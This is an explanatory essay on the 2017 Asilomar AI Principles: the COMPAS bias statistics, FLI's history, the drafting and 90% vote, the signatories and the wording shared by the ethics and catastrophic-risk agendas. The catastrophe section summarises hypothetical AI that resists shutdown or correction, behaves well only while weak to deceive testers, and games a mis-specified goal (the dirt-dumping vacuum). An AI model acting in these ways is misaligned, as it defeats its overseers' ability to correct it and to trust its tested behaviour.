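# The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles and the attempt to join AI ethics with catastrophic risk

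## What were the two agendas that met at Asilomar in 2017?

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are 23 short statements about how people should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, settled the list with the participants of a conference it held in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The list was unusual because it combined two agendas. One came out of harms that people could already document, and it includes Principle 12, on people's right to control the data they generate, and Principle 15, on sharing the wealth that AI creates. The other came out of arguments about machines that nobody had built, and it includes Principle 21, on risks to the existence of humanity, and Principle 22, on AI systems that improve themselves. Some researchers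 who cared about one agenda regarded the other as a distraction.

### Harms from systems in use

The AI ethics agenda addresses harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy, opaque decisions and unequal gains from AI systems that companies and governments already run. One example from 2016 is the scoring of criminal defendants in American courts.

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Officials use these scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and judges in some states see them at sentencing. One widely used product, Northpointe's COMPAS, turned the answers to 137 questions, none about race, into a score from 1 to 10. Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson investigated it in *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016 by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. They began with two arrests near Fort Lauderdale, Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and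 black, and a friend had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter worth a total of $80; her record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 (high risk) and Prater a 3 (low risk). Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

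Two cases prove little, so the reporters also followed 7,214 people whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. The counts below come from ProPublica's companion article on method, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Reoffended" means a new arrest within two years, and "flagged" means a medium or high score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
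| Of these, flagged | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, not flagged | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| All flagged | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

The scandal was that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. A defender of the score can point to the last line of the table, which shows that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings are correct, and arithmetic explains how. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *T* the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, and *F* the share of everyone else whom it flags. Among flagged people, the share who reoffend is then *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*). In these counts *p* is 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. If *T* and *F* had been equal across the two groups, a flag would have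 been right more often for black defendants, so equally reliable flags require different error rates. Better software cannot remove this conflict unless it raises no false alarms at all, so somebody has to decide whether a court owes defendants equal error rates or equally reliable flags.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the reporters had assembled their data and put the overall reoffending rate at 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The values of *p* above are therefore too high, but the error has little effect on the false-alarm rates, which were the basis for the charge of discrimination. A more basic reason to doubt *p* is that it counts arrests, and heavier policing of a neighbourhood produces more of them.

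Northpointe rejected the analysis and kept its exact calculations secret as proprietary, so defendants could not find out what had produced their scores. In Wisconsin in 2013, a judge looked at the scores of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge threw out a plea deal that would have meant a year in county jail and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison. He later cut this to 18 months, which he thought he would probably have given without COMPAS. Principle 8 of the Asilomar list, on explanations for automated decisions in court, applies to cases like this.

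Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician about to publish a book on such models, welcomed the investigation on her blog, mathbabe, the next day. In *ProPublica report* (2016), she wrote that it explained in human terms what biased algorithms look like. According to the course notes *Bias and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems*, the simple message and public data greatly accelerated research on fairness in machine learning.

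### Catastrophe from systems not yet built

The catastrophic-risk agenda is work on the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. It has its own vocabulary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, whereas COMPAS does one. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across those tasks. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or its successors, and each improvement speeds up the next. If the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, any number of rounds would fit into two years. Real improvements would hit limits of hardware and ideas long before that, and how far the process would speed up is disputed. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for instance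 through a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought these ideas to a wide audience in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that people may one day build AGI, and that an AGI that is good at AI research could turn itself into a superintelligence, or build one, possibly very fast. In his view, high intelligence does not guarantee good aims, and a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, even one as trivial as making paperclips. Whatever its goal, steps such as staying switched on and acquiring resources would help it. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to stop people from correcting it, and it would be able to outwit them. It might also behave well while it was weak, so good behavior in testing would be poor evidence of safety.

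Parts of this can be stated as ordinary engineering problems. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) points out that a system which picks the actions that best complete its task will avoid anything that would stop it from continuing. It would therefore have reason to resist a shutdown, even without a survival instinct. The paper takes its example of a wrong goal from a standard AI textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when it should have been told to keep the floor clean, so it repeatedly dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again.

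The catastrophic-risk agenda had no data comparable to the Broward County table. A panel convened by the main American association of AI researchers in 2008–09 reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid self-improvement by AI, although it too wanted more research. Russell and colleagues answer that even a non-negligible probability of AI succeeding justifies the research, just as a householder buys insurance without expecting a fire. They add that experts have a poor record of ruling things out. For example, Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

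This is a decent argument for the modest research spending they want, but it does not settle how much attention such research should draw away from problems in courts and labour markets. Even people who signed the Asilomar list disagreed openly about that. The computer scientist Dan Weld, a signatory, agreed with Principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. But in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), he objected that the principle seemed to imply superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and said job loss worried him much more.

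### The Future of Life Institute before 2017

FLI came from the catastrophic-risk side. Its five founders were Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and the researchers Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tallinn had already co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, and CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) announced FLI's launch. Tegmark, FLI's president, described the motive as a race between the power of the technology and people's wisdom in managing it, and Malay Mail (2015) quoted him as saying that all the investment so far had gone into making systems more intelligent.

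Even so, FLI covered nearer-term subjects from the start. The panel at its launch at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014 included Andrew McAfee on economic disparity, Frank Wilczek on near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn on long-term AI (Tegmark 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*).

The next step was a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in early January 2015. FLI let in no journalists, and nobody could repeat a speaker's words without permission. Three founders of the AI company DeepMind sat on the organising committee with senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (FLI, 2015) lists sessions on the economic impact of AI, on how and when people might create human-level AI, on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and on law and ethics. Bostrom and Elon Musk,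 the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke about the intelligence explosion. The lawyers and ethicists had questions such as who pays when a self-driving car kills someone.

The meeting produced an open letter, which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. It eventually drew more than 11,000 signatures, including those of Stephen Hawking and of Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known researchers in machine learning. The letter, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. This wording probably helped, because researchers who thought the intelligence explosion was nonsense could still sign in good conscience.

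Superintelligence came up in the attachment, a list of research priorities that became the article by Russell and colleagues. This list is the clearest forerunner of the Asilomar document, because it puts a short-term agenda and a long-term one side by side and gives them a common structure. The same four technical headings appear in both halves:

- verification, or proof that a system has the properties its designers specified;
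- validity, which asks whether they specified the right thing;
- security against manipulation;
- control by people once the system is running.

The vacuum cleaner example comes under validity in the short-term half, and the difficulty of giving a very powerful system human values comes under validity in the long-term half. On this view, the two agendas share a problem and differ in how much damage a failure can do.

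The short-term half covers unemployment, privacy, liability and autonomous weapons, but not discrimination by algorithms, although Wisconsin's prisons and courts had been using the COMPAS risk-assessment tool since 2012. It mentions race only in a remark about who might lose from automation. FLI's near-term agenda in 2015 was thus narrower than the one ProPublica's readers would have recognised a year later.

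Within days, Musk gave FLI $10 million for research, mostly for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics (CSER, 2015). He cited the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." In July 2015 FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million. Up to $6 million of this came from Musk's gift, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million from its programme on global catastrophic risks.

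The funders were mainly worried about catastrophe, but they supported a mix of projects. Those listed in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) include one on keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values, one on the economic effects of AI, and one by Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University on making AI systems explain their decisions to people, which could have helped Paul Zilly.

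### The precedent of 1975

FLI held the follow-up to its Puerto Rico conference at Asilomar, a place scientists already associated with self-restraint. Blue and Hogan (2024) recount the earlier history in *Getting democracy wrong*. In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues proposed inserting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium of the human gut. Combining DNA from different organisms, known as recombinant DNA, was new, and other scientists worried about what such hybrids might do. In 1974 a committee under Berg published an open letter asking researchers to halt the work until they better understood the hazards. This led to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with a few lawyers and journalists, spent four days at Asilomar working out terms for resuming the work.

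Their answer was to contain new organisms with physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and to use biological barriers, such as bacterial strains too weak to live outside the laboratory, in case any escaped. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines for the work it paid for, which gave laboratories a financial reason to comply. Many scientists came to regard Asilomar as proof that a field could govern itself, though critics have long complained that it kept the public out. Berg attributed its success to a narrow focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. The AI researchers who met there in 2017 had no moratorium to lift, and their principles covered a wider range of concerns, from courtroom software to superintelligence.

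## How were the principles drafted, and who signed them?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the first version of the list before the Asilomar conference. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, collected views on how to manage the technology, and condensed the overlapping ones into a set of principles. They then surveyed the invitees, who suggested improvements and further principles, and revised the list heavily before the meeting. FLI said the conference was meant to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist".

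Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, signed partly because of this groundwork. Stanford University, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE had recently put out proposals, and Lin saw little need for one more. He told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that FLI had done something like a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. The comparison is a little generous, because FLI did not name the reports in its account of the drafting, and readers of a meta-analysis can see which studies went into it and how the analyst weighed them.

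### Who came, and what they discussed

The conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017, straight after a two-day workshop for researchers with FLI grants. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, which is far too high. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists 156 people, including FLI staff. The list omits at least one attendee, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who spoke at the conference, but a few omissions would not bring the total near 1,000.

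Most of the big AI companies had people there, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. So did the small institutes that worked on catastrophic risk. Economists, philosophers and lawyers also came, along with Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the event and spoke at it.

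The blogger Scott Alexander attended despite protesting that he had never programmed anything harder than a greeting. His Slate Star Codex post, *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, is the most candid account by a participant. He thought the organisers had been clever to schedule a few days on autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, and "sandwich an afternoon on superintelligence into the middle". Researchers who feared for their reputations could tell colleagues they had come for the other topics. One speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who had hidden his study of AI safety from his professor, and later learned that the professor was also studying it in secret.

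FLI's programme matches Alexander's account of the order of the sessions, but it matches his account of how much time each topic got less closely. Friday was mostly about economics, and Sunday morning was about law, policy and ethics. Advanced AI took up all of Saturday, two of the five main sessions, with human-level AI in the morning and superintelligence in the afternoon. The workshop beforehand also included a panel on whether recursive self-improvement would be fast, slow or impossible.

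Alexander admired the result but questioned whether the agreement was real. He wrote that the conference left everyone believing that everyone agreed on the value of research into AI's goals, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". His doubt is a good reason to look closely at how FLI measured agreement on the principles.

### The breakout groups

FLI scheduled two-hour breakout sessions after lunch on Friday and Saturday, in which small groups reviewed the revised list and gave detailed comments. They added several principles, improved others, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle.

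Alexander thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes" and found it very funny to watch brilliant people argue over them. Friends at other tables told him that reactions ran from eye-rolling to deep emotional investment. A Harvard professor moderated his own table, explaining the moral idea behind each proposal and steering the group to an answer that seemed obvious in hindsight. His girlfriend reported that people at other tables all but came to blows.

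Much of this is second-hand, and Alexander does not say which proposals caused the rows. The conference rules discouraged participants from reporting who had said what. The rows may just as well have been about privacy or weapons as about superintelligence. Gizmodo Australia also reported that discussions were often contentious, but gave no details.

Lin gave a more structural explanation for the difficulty, telling Gizmodo Australia that this was "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity". Doctors, lawyers and civil engineers need set qualifications and usually a licence, so a professional body can write a code of ethics and knows who has to follow it. Anyone who can write code can work on AI, even without a degree, and the field includes programmers, roboticists, statisticians and others who do not think of themselves as one profession. The Asilomar participants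 therefore had to find standards for a group with no agreed membership, and in practice FLI decided who counted as a member by choosing whom to invite.

Lin also noticed that participants talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but very little about what those values are. He thought technologists were understandably uncomfortable with that question. Leaving it open probably made agreement easier, since people with quite different values can all support the idea that machines should respect human values.

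### What 90% support proves

After the breakout groups, FLI surveyed all participants on each version of each principle. It kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. Neither FLI's account of the process nor its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* includes the vote shares or the rejected versions. FLI also did not report how many people answered the survey, so the 90% threshold is the main evidence of how much the participants agreed.

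Each principle needed 90% support, so a small minority could block it. With 100 voters, 11 dissenters would have been enough, and if all 156 people on Conn's list voted, 16 would have been. The conference included many researchers who were publicly sceptical about superintelligence and many who thought it the most important issue. Either camp could probably have found 16 votes to block the other's principles, but neither did so for any principle on the final list.

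The test is much weaker for the list as a whole. Suppose again that there are 100 voters and that each of the 23 principles gets exactly 90 votes. Each principle then has 10 dissenters, which makes 230 dissents in all. The number of voters who endorsed the whole list could be anywhere from zero, if those dissents were spread evenly, to 90, if the same 10 people rejected every principle. If each person's dissents were independent of one another, about 9% of voters (0.9^23) would endorse all 23.

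More generally, if a share *d* of voters rejects each of *n* principles, the share that accepts all of them is at least 1 − *nd*. This gives some firmer results for smaller groups of principles:

| Principles | Voters certain to have supported all of them, at 90% each |
|---|---|
| Any one | 90% |
| Any two, such as Principle 12 on privacy and Principle 21 on existential risk | 80% |
| All five longer-term principles | 50% |
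| All 23 | 0% |

The second row matters most for joining the two agendas. At least four in five voters must have supported both principles in any pair, including pairs with one from each agenda. That is real common ground, which two hostile factions would not have reached by simply combining their lists. But every principle would have needed more than 95.6% support to guarantee that even one person endorsed the entire list.

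Signatories also had different reasons for supporting the same principle. Dan Weld had reservations about Principle 19 but supported it because he opposes unjustified assumptions about anything. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also signed and supported Principle 19. He argued that AI safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers prepare for the worst case.

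The vote also did not measure priorities. FLI asked about each principle separately, so a participant could support the principles on both privacy and recursive self-improvement while thinking one far more urgent than the other. The survey therefore did not settle the dispute between the two agendas, which had largely been about which problem deserved more money and attention.

Finally, a high threshold encourages vague wording, because if 11 people in 100 can block a sentence, the drafters have good reason to remove anything that 11 people might dislike. Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, acknowledged that the phrase "beneficial intelligence" was vague and told Gizmodo Australia that he hoped people would interpret it in many ways. He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as the tools' power. This is a reasonable aim for a first attempt, but the vague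 wording makes 90% support less impressive than it sounds.

### The signatures

FLI put the finished list on its website and invited anyone to sign, so the signatories are a much larger and looser group than the people who voted. The page is now dated 11 August 2017, but people began signing months earlier. In late January GeekWire reported more than 800 signatories. On 31 January CSER (2017), whose researchers and advisers had helped to develop the principles, put the number at over 1,500. Gizmodo Australia, also in early 2017, reported nearly 2,300, including 880 researchers in AI and robotics.

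An older tally on the Future of Life Institute's page lists 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others. The later total is 5,720, with 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others. Researchers' share of signatories fell from about 38% in the first weeks to 31%. Still, nearly 1,800 researchers is more than ten times the number of people at the conference, so the principles had support in the field beyond FLI's guests.

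The total is modest compared with those of the Future of Life Institute's other campaigns. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 11,251 signatures for the 2015 letter on research priorities and 34,378 for a letter from researchers against autonomous weapons. Publicity differed from letter to letter, so the numbers are only a rough guide to opinion. But the weapons letter dealt with a single subject, while the principles are a list of 23 statements, any of which a reader might object to.

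The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that, for all published signatures on its open letters, it confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has someone on its vetting team review the entries. It marks a signature as verified only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can point to a public declaration. It is unclear how much of this FLI was already doing in 2017. That uncertainty matters little for the best-known names, since many of those people had attended the conference or spoke publicly about having signed.

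Several signatories ran or helped to run leading AI laboratories. Hassabis signed, as did Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI also signed, as did Guruduth Banavar, a vice-president at IBM Research.

The academics included Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Anca Dragan, also of Berkeley, works on how robots and people interact, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was mainly worried about autonomous weapons. Francesca Rossi, who had helped to organise the conference, signed but wanted Principle 10, on aligning highly autonomous AI systems with human values, to also cover systems that advise a human decision-maker.

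The public figures included Musk, Stephen Hawking, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the writer Sam Harris and Gordon-Levitt. Lin was glad to have an actor involved, because he thought films had more influence than almost anything else on how people imagine AI.

Fewer well-known signatories came from civil society. The most notable was Romero, the ACLU's executive director, whose organisation had long dealt with the courts and police forces that were starting to use risk scores. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who headed the non-profit AI-Austin, also signed. The Dutch politician Kees Verhoeven was one of the few prominent signatories who held elected office.

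### Who was missing

Blue and Hogan write that six scholars of AI ethics were "conspicuously absent" from both the conference and the signatories: Emily Bender, Meredith Broussard, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru, Safiya Noble and Meredith Whittaker. They also list the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms of AI from outside the big technology companies.

The list needs two corrections. Whittaker did attend, according to Conn, who names her in the caption to the group photograph, but this does not prove that she signed. DAIR could not have attended or signed, because Gebru founded it in December 2021, almost five years after the conference.

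None of the other five is on Conn's list of participants, though all of them could have signed in 2017. But some were not yet the leading figures that Blue and Hogan describe, and FLI can hardly be blamed for not foreseeing their careers. Gebru and Buolamwini were still graduate students, and their joint study of errors in face-analysis software came out in 2018, as did Noble's book on racism in search engines. The well-known paper on large language models by Bender, Gebru and others followed in 2021.

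A better objection to the guest list is that people who worked mainly on catastrophic risk far outnumbered those who represented AI ethics. By January 2017 Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson had published their investigation of COMPAS, and Cathy O'Neil had published her book on harmful models. None of the three is on Conn's list, although the principles include one on automated decisions in court. AI ethics did have some representatives. Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, spoke on the panel about AI and law, and Romero spoke on policy. Later that year Crawford and Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The imbalance is unsurprising given who was organising and paying for the event.

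The other obvious gap was geographical. Alexander wrote that the participants were mostly Americans and Europeans, some with good connections in their own governments. When they discussed how to prevent an arms race in AI, they realised they lacked similar contacts among researchers in China and Russia, so Alexander asked his blog's readers for introductions. Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu spoke at the conference, but one executive gave the group little connection to China, whose cooperation any agreement on AI races would need.

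### What a signature committed anyone to

Signing the principles created no enforceable obligation. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) form invites visitors to "demonstrate your support" by adding their own names. Signatories therefore spoke for themselves, and a laboratory head's signature did not bind the laboratory. In a statement included in the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers said they hoped the principles would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals". Gizmodo Australia noted that FLI had made no provision for enforcing or updating the list, and that a developer who ignored it would face no consequences.

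Signing therefore required little, so a signature is better evidence of what someone was willing to say in public than of what they were prepared to give up. Public support still mattered in 2017, at least for the longer-term principles. If researchers had recently been hiding their interest in AI safety from their own professors, then the signatures of Bengio, LeCun and Hassabis on a text about superintelligence made the subject easier for others to take up.

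Lin believed that norms could influence behaviour even without legal penalties. He cited the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. The United States had never joined it, he said, but complied anyway because of the consequences of breaking such a strong norm. But in January 2020 the American government lifted its own restriction on using these mines outside the Korean peninsula. Lin also told Conn that principles were much better than nothing, but that people were in for a rough ride if principles were their main line of defence.

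## What do the 23 principles say, and how does the wording join the two agendas?

The drafters sorted the principles under three headings. Research Issues (1 to 5) deals with how people fund and conduct AI research. Ethics and Values (6 to 18), the longest part, covers most of the AI ethics agenda's concerns, from privacy to weapons. Longer-term Issues (19 to 23) deals with AI much more capable than any that existed in 2017.

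| No. | Name | Gist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research Goal | Research should aim at beneficial intelligence |
| 2 | Research Funding | Investment in AI should come with money for research on beneficial use |
| 3 | Science-Policy Link | Researchers and policy-makers should talk constructively |
| 4 | Research Culture | Researchers and developers should cooperate, trust each other and be open |
| 5 | Race Avoidance | Development teams should cooperate so that nobody skimps on safety |
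| 6 | Safety | Systems should be safe and secure as long as they run, verifiably so where feasible |
| 7 | Failure Transparency | If a system does harm, people should be able to find out why |
| 8 | Judicial Transparency | Autonomous systems in court decisions should give explanations that a human authority can audit |
| 9 | Responsibility | Designers and builders share moral responsibility for advanced AI |
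| 10 | Value Alignment | The goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems should match human values |
| 11 | Human Values | Systems should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
| 12 | Personal Privacy | People should control the data they generate |
| 13 | Liberty and Privacy | AI applied to personal data must not unreasonably limit liberty |
| 14 | Shared Benefit | AI should benefit as many people as possible |
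| 15 | Shared Prosperity | The wealth from AI should reach all of humanity |
| 16 | Human Control | People should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI |
| 17 | Non-subversion | Control of highly advanced AI should not undermine civic life |
| 18 | AI Arms Race | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| 19 | Capability Caution | No strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI |
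| 20 | Importance | Advanced AI could change life on Earth profoundly and needs matching care |
| 21 | Risks | Efforts against AI risks must match the risks' expected impact |
| 22 | Recursive Self-Improvement | Self-improving or self-replicating AI must be under strict controls |
| 23 | Common Good | Superintelligence should serve shared ideals and all of humanity |

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, said in *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017) that such a list was difficult to write because the principles had to be general enough for people to agree on but specific enough not to be empty.

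As a result, few of the principles assign a duty to anyone. Only four identify who should act: development teams in Principle 5, designers and builders in 9, humans in general in 16, and "we" in 19. Most of the others describe a desirable state of affairs. Dan Weld complained about this in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*. He fervently hoped that the world would avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, but he could not see what force Principle 18 had, since a race involves at least two sides and each can blame the other. John Havens, who ran an AI ethics initiative at IEEE, told Conn (2017) in *John C. Havens Interview* that Principle 9 should also cover the organisations that employ the designers, because an engineer with moral doubts about an assignment can usually only quit or blow the whistle.

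The drafters used "must" only in principles 13 (liberty), 21 (risks) and 22 (self-improvement). The last two are in the longer-term part, which is surprising given how many participants were sceptical about superintelligence.

### The missing principle on discrimination

No principle covers discrimination or bias, and neither word appears in the list. The word "fair" appears once in the text on the Future of Life Institute website, in a research question under Principle 2 about making legal systems "more fair and efficient".

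The principles closest to a rule against discrimination do not fill that gap. Principle 8 addresses the secrecy Paul Zilly faced in Wisconsin, although it requires an explanation that "a competent human authority" can audit and does not mention the defendant. But a well-explained risk score could still have the unequal false-alarm rates that ProPublica found. Shared Prosperity (15) is about wealth. Shared Benefit (14) is about how many people benefit, and a system can help most people while treating a minority worse. Patrick Lin told Conn that Shared Benefit implies consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and that such reasoning might approve of severely harming a small group if the wider community gained enough. He was not discussing race, but a rule against discrimination exists largely to prevent such trade-offs.

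Principle 11, Human Values, comes closest to addressing discrimination, because it mentions rights, and international human rights law includes a right not to suffer discrimination. A lawyer could build an argument on that, but the principle gives a programmer nothing to test when checking a risk score.

Other organisations were already writing more usable principles. *Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019) collects 22 sets, including one that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society for computer scientists, issued in the same month as the Asilomar conference. That set's first item is about bias, and another is that institutions should routinely test whether their models cause discriminatory harm. In May 2017 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence acknowledged, in a principle called Fairness, that AI may create new inequality and discrimination. The European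 Parliament's 2016 recommendations on robotics had an item called Justice, but it concerned the distribution of benefits and the price of care robots, so it was closer to Asilomar Principles 14 and 15.

Clarke also counted how many of 50 principles for responsible AI each document reflected at least modestly. The count was 11 for the Asilomar list and 5 for the computing association's. Although the Asilomar list was broader, it left this subject out.

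Ignorance does not explain the omission. In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, recalled talks about automated decisions on parole and mortgages. FLI's August 2017 article on Principle 5, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), listed risks ranging "from unintended bias and discrimination to potential accidental catastrophe". This treats discrimination as a defect that careful developers would catch. Sometimes it is, but no amount of testing could have settled which kind of equality a court should demand of COMPAS.

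The moral status of machines is also covered by a research question instead of a principle. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who works on machine consciousness, told Conn (2017), in *Susan Schneider Interview*, that the subject was absent from the list. Principle 2 does include a question about what legal and ethical status AI should have, but no principle covers how people should treat a machine that can feel.

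### Wording that serves both agendas

The longer-term section begins at Principle 19, but its vocabulary appears earlier, with "advanced AI systems" in Principle 9, "highly autonomous AI systems" in Principle 10 and "highly advanced AI systems" in Principle 17.

Value Alignment (10) is the clearest example. It reflects Bostrom's worry that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal could be fatal, but the drafters put it under Ethics and Values, next to dignity and rights, where it can mean several things. In *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (Conn, 2017), Yampolskiy called it "just a fancy way of saying" that people should keep control of their robots and digital assistants. Anca Dragan told the Future of Life Institute that robots would not try to revolt but would optimise whatever people told them to, so people had to ask for the world they actually wanted. Her version applies to a vacuum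 cleaner that dumps out its own dirt as well as to a superintelligence.

The word "highly" weakens Principle 10's connection to systems in use. In *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?*, Conn (2017) reports that Toby Walsh wanted to delete it because even "a lowly autonomous system" should be aligned with human values, and that he thought people should start enforcing the principle at once. As written, the principle leaves out much of the software that was doing harm in 2017. It would have applied to COMPAS with Walsh's change and Francesca Rossi's extension to systems that advise people.

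Principle 23 extends Principles 14 and 15, on sharing benefits and wealth, to superintelligence. Greene called Shared Benefit "basically another version of the common good principle". He argued for settling the matter early, using the veil of ignorance, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi that a fair arrangement is one people would choose if they did not know who they were going to be. In 2017 nobody knew which company or country would build the most powerful AI, so everybody had some reason to agree that the winner should share. Once somebody has won, that winner has a strong reason to disagree. This is a good argument, but Greene conceded that some firms and countries were already likelier to win than others, and many of the people at Asilomar worked for the likelier winners.

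Yoshua Bengio linked the two agendas causally. He said that people are more likely to misuse AI in a violent and unequal society, which makes shared benefits "very central to the safety question" (Conn, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality*). If he is right, Principle 15 lowers the risk of catastrophe even if nobody builds a superintelligence. Bengio gave no evidence on the size of the effect, and rich people in equal societies can misuse AI too, but his causal argument still connects the agendas more firmly than a shared word does.

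In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, Yampolskiy predicted that advanced AI would worsen inequality, because early access to superior decision-making tools would make the rich richer and help dictators stay in power. He added that AI might also greatly extend life, which would remove death as one of the main ways power changes hands.

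The general wording on sharing committed companies to little. The Partnership on AI, an alliance founded by large technology companies, promises in the first of its *Tenets* to "benefit and empower as many people as possible", which is almost the same wording as Principle 14. Guruduth Banavar of IBM, however, wanted to change Principle 15 so that prosperity would be available "as an opportunity to the broadest population". This would have changed the principle from a commitment about results to one about opportunities.

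Principle 5, Race Avoidance, works for both agendas because it does not specify what the teams are racing to build or which safety standards they might neglect. The Future of Life Institute (2017) said that it covers companies, whereas Principle 18 covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Havens and Schneider both supported Principle 5, but with different dangers in mind. Havens used "safety" broadly enough to include personal data, and said he would choose a car that did not harvest his facial expressions and eye movements over one that did. Schneider was thinking about a race that ended in superintelligence and put humanity's existence at risk.

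The two also shared the problem that rivals have little reason to obey them. Conn quoted Elon Musk as saying that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought the principle would be hard to police except through people accepting it.

Even Principle 18 drew support for different reasons. Walsh worried about what he called "stupid AI", weapons that armies were already developing and that could not tell soldiers from civilians. Yampolskiy thought an AI arms race would probably lead to an existential catastrophe.

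### Principle 19: limits on what AI can do

Principle 19 begins with "There being no consensus" and concludes that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Written out in full, the inference has a step that the text leaves unstated:

1. Researchers do not agree on how capable AI can become.
2. When researchers do not agree on something, people should not make strong assumptions about it.
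3. So people should not make strong assumptions about where AI's capabilities will stop.

Step 2 is doubtful as a general rule, because experts can disagree even when the evidence clearly favours one side. It makes better sense as advice on planning, because a researcher convinced that AI will stall can still agree that governments should not stake public safety on that belief.

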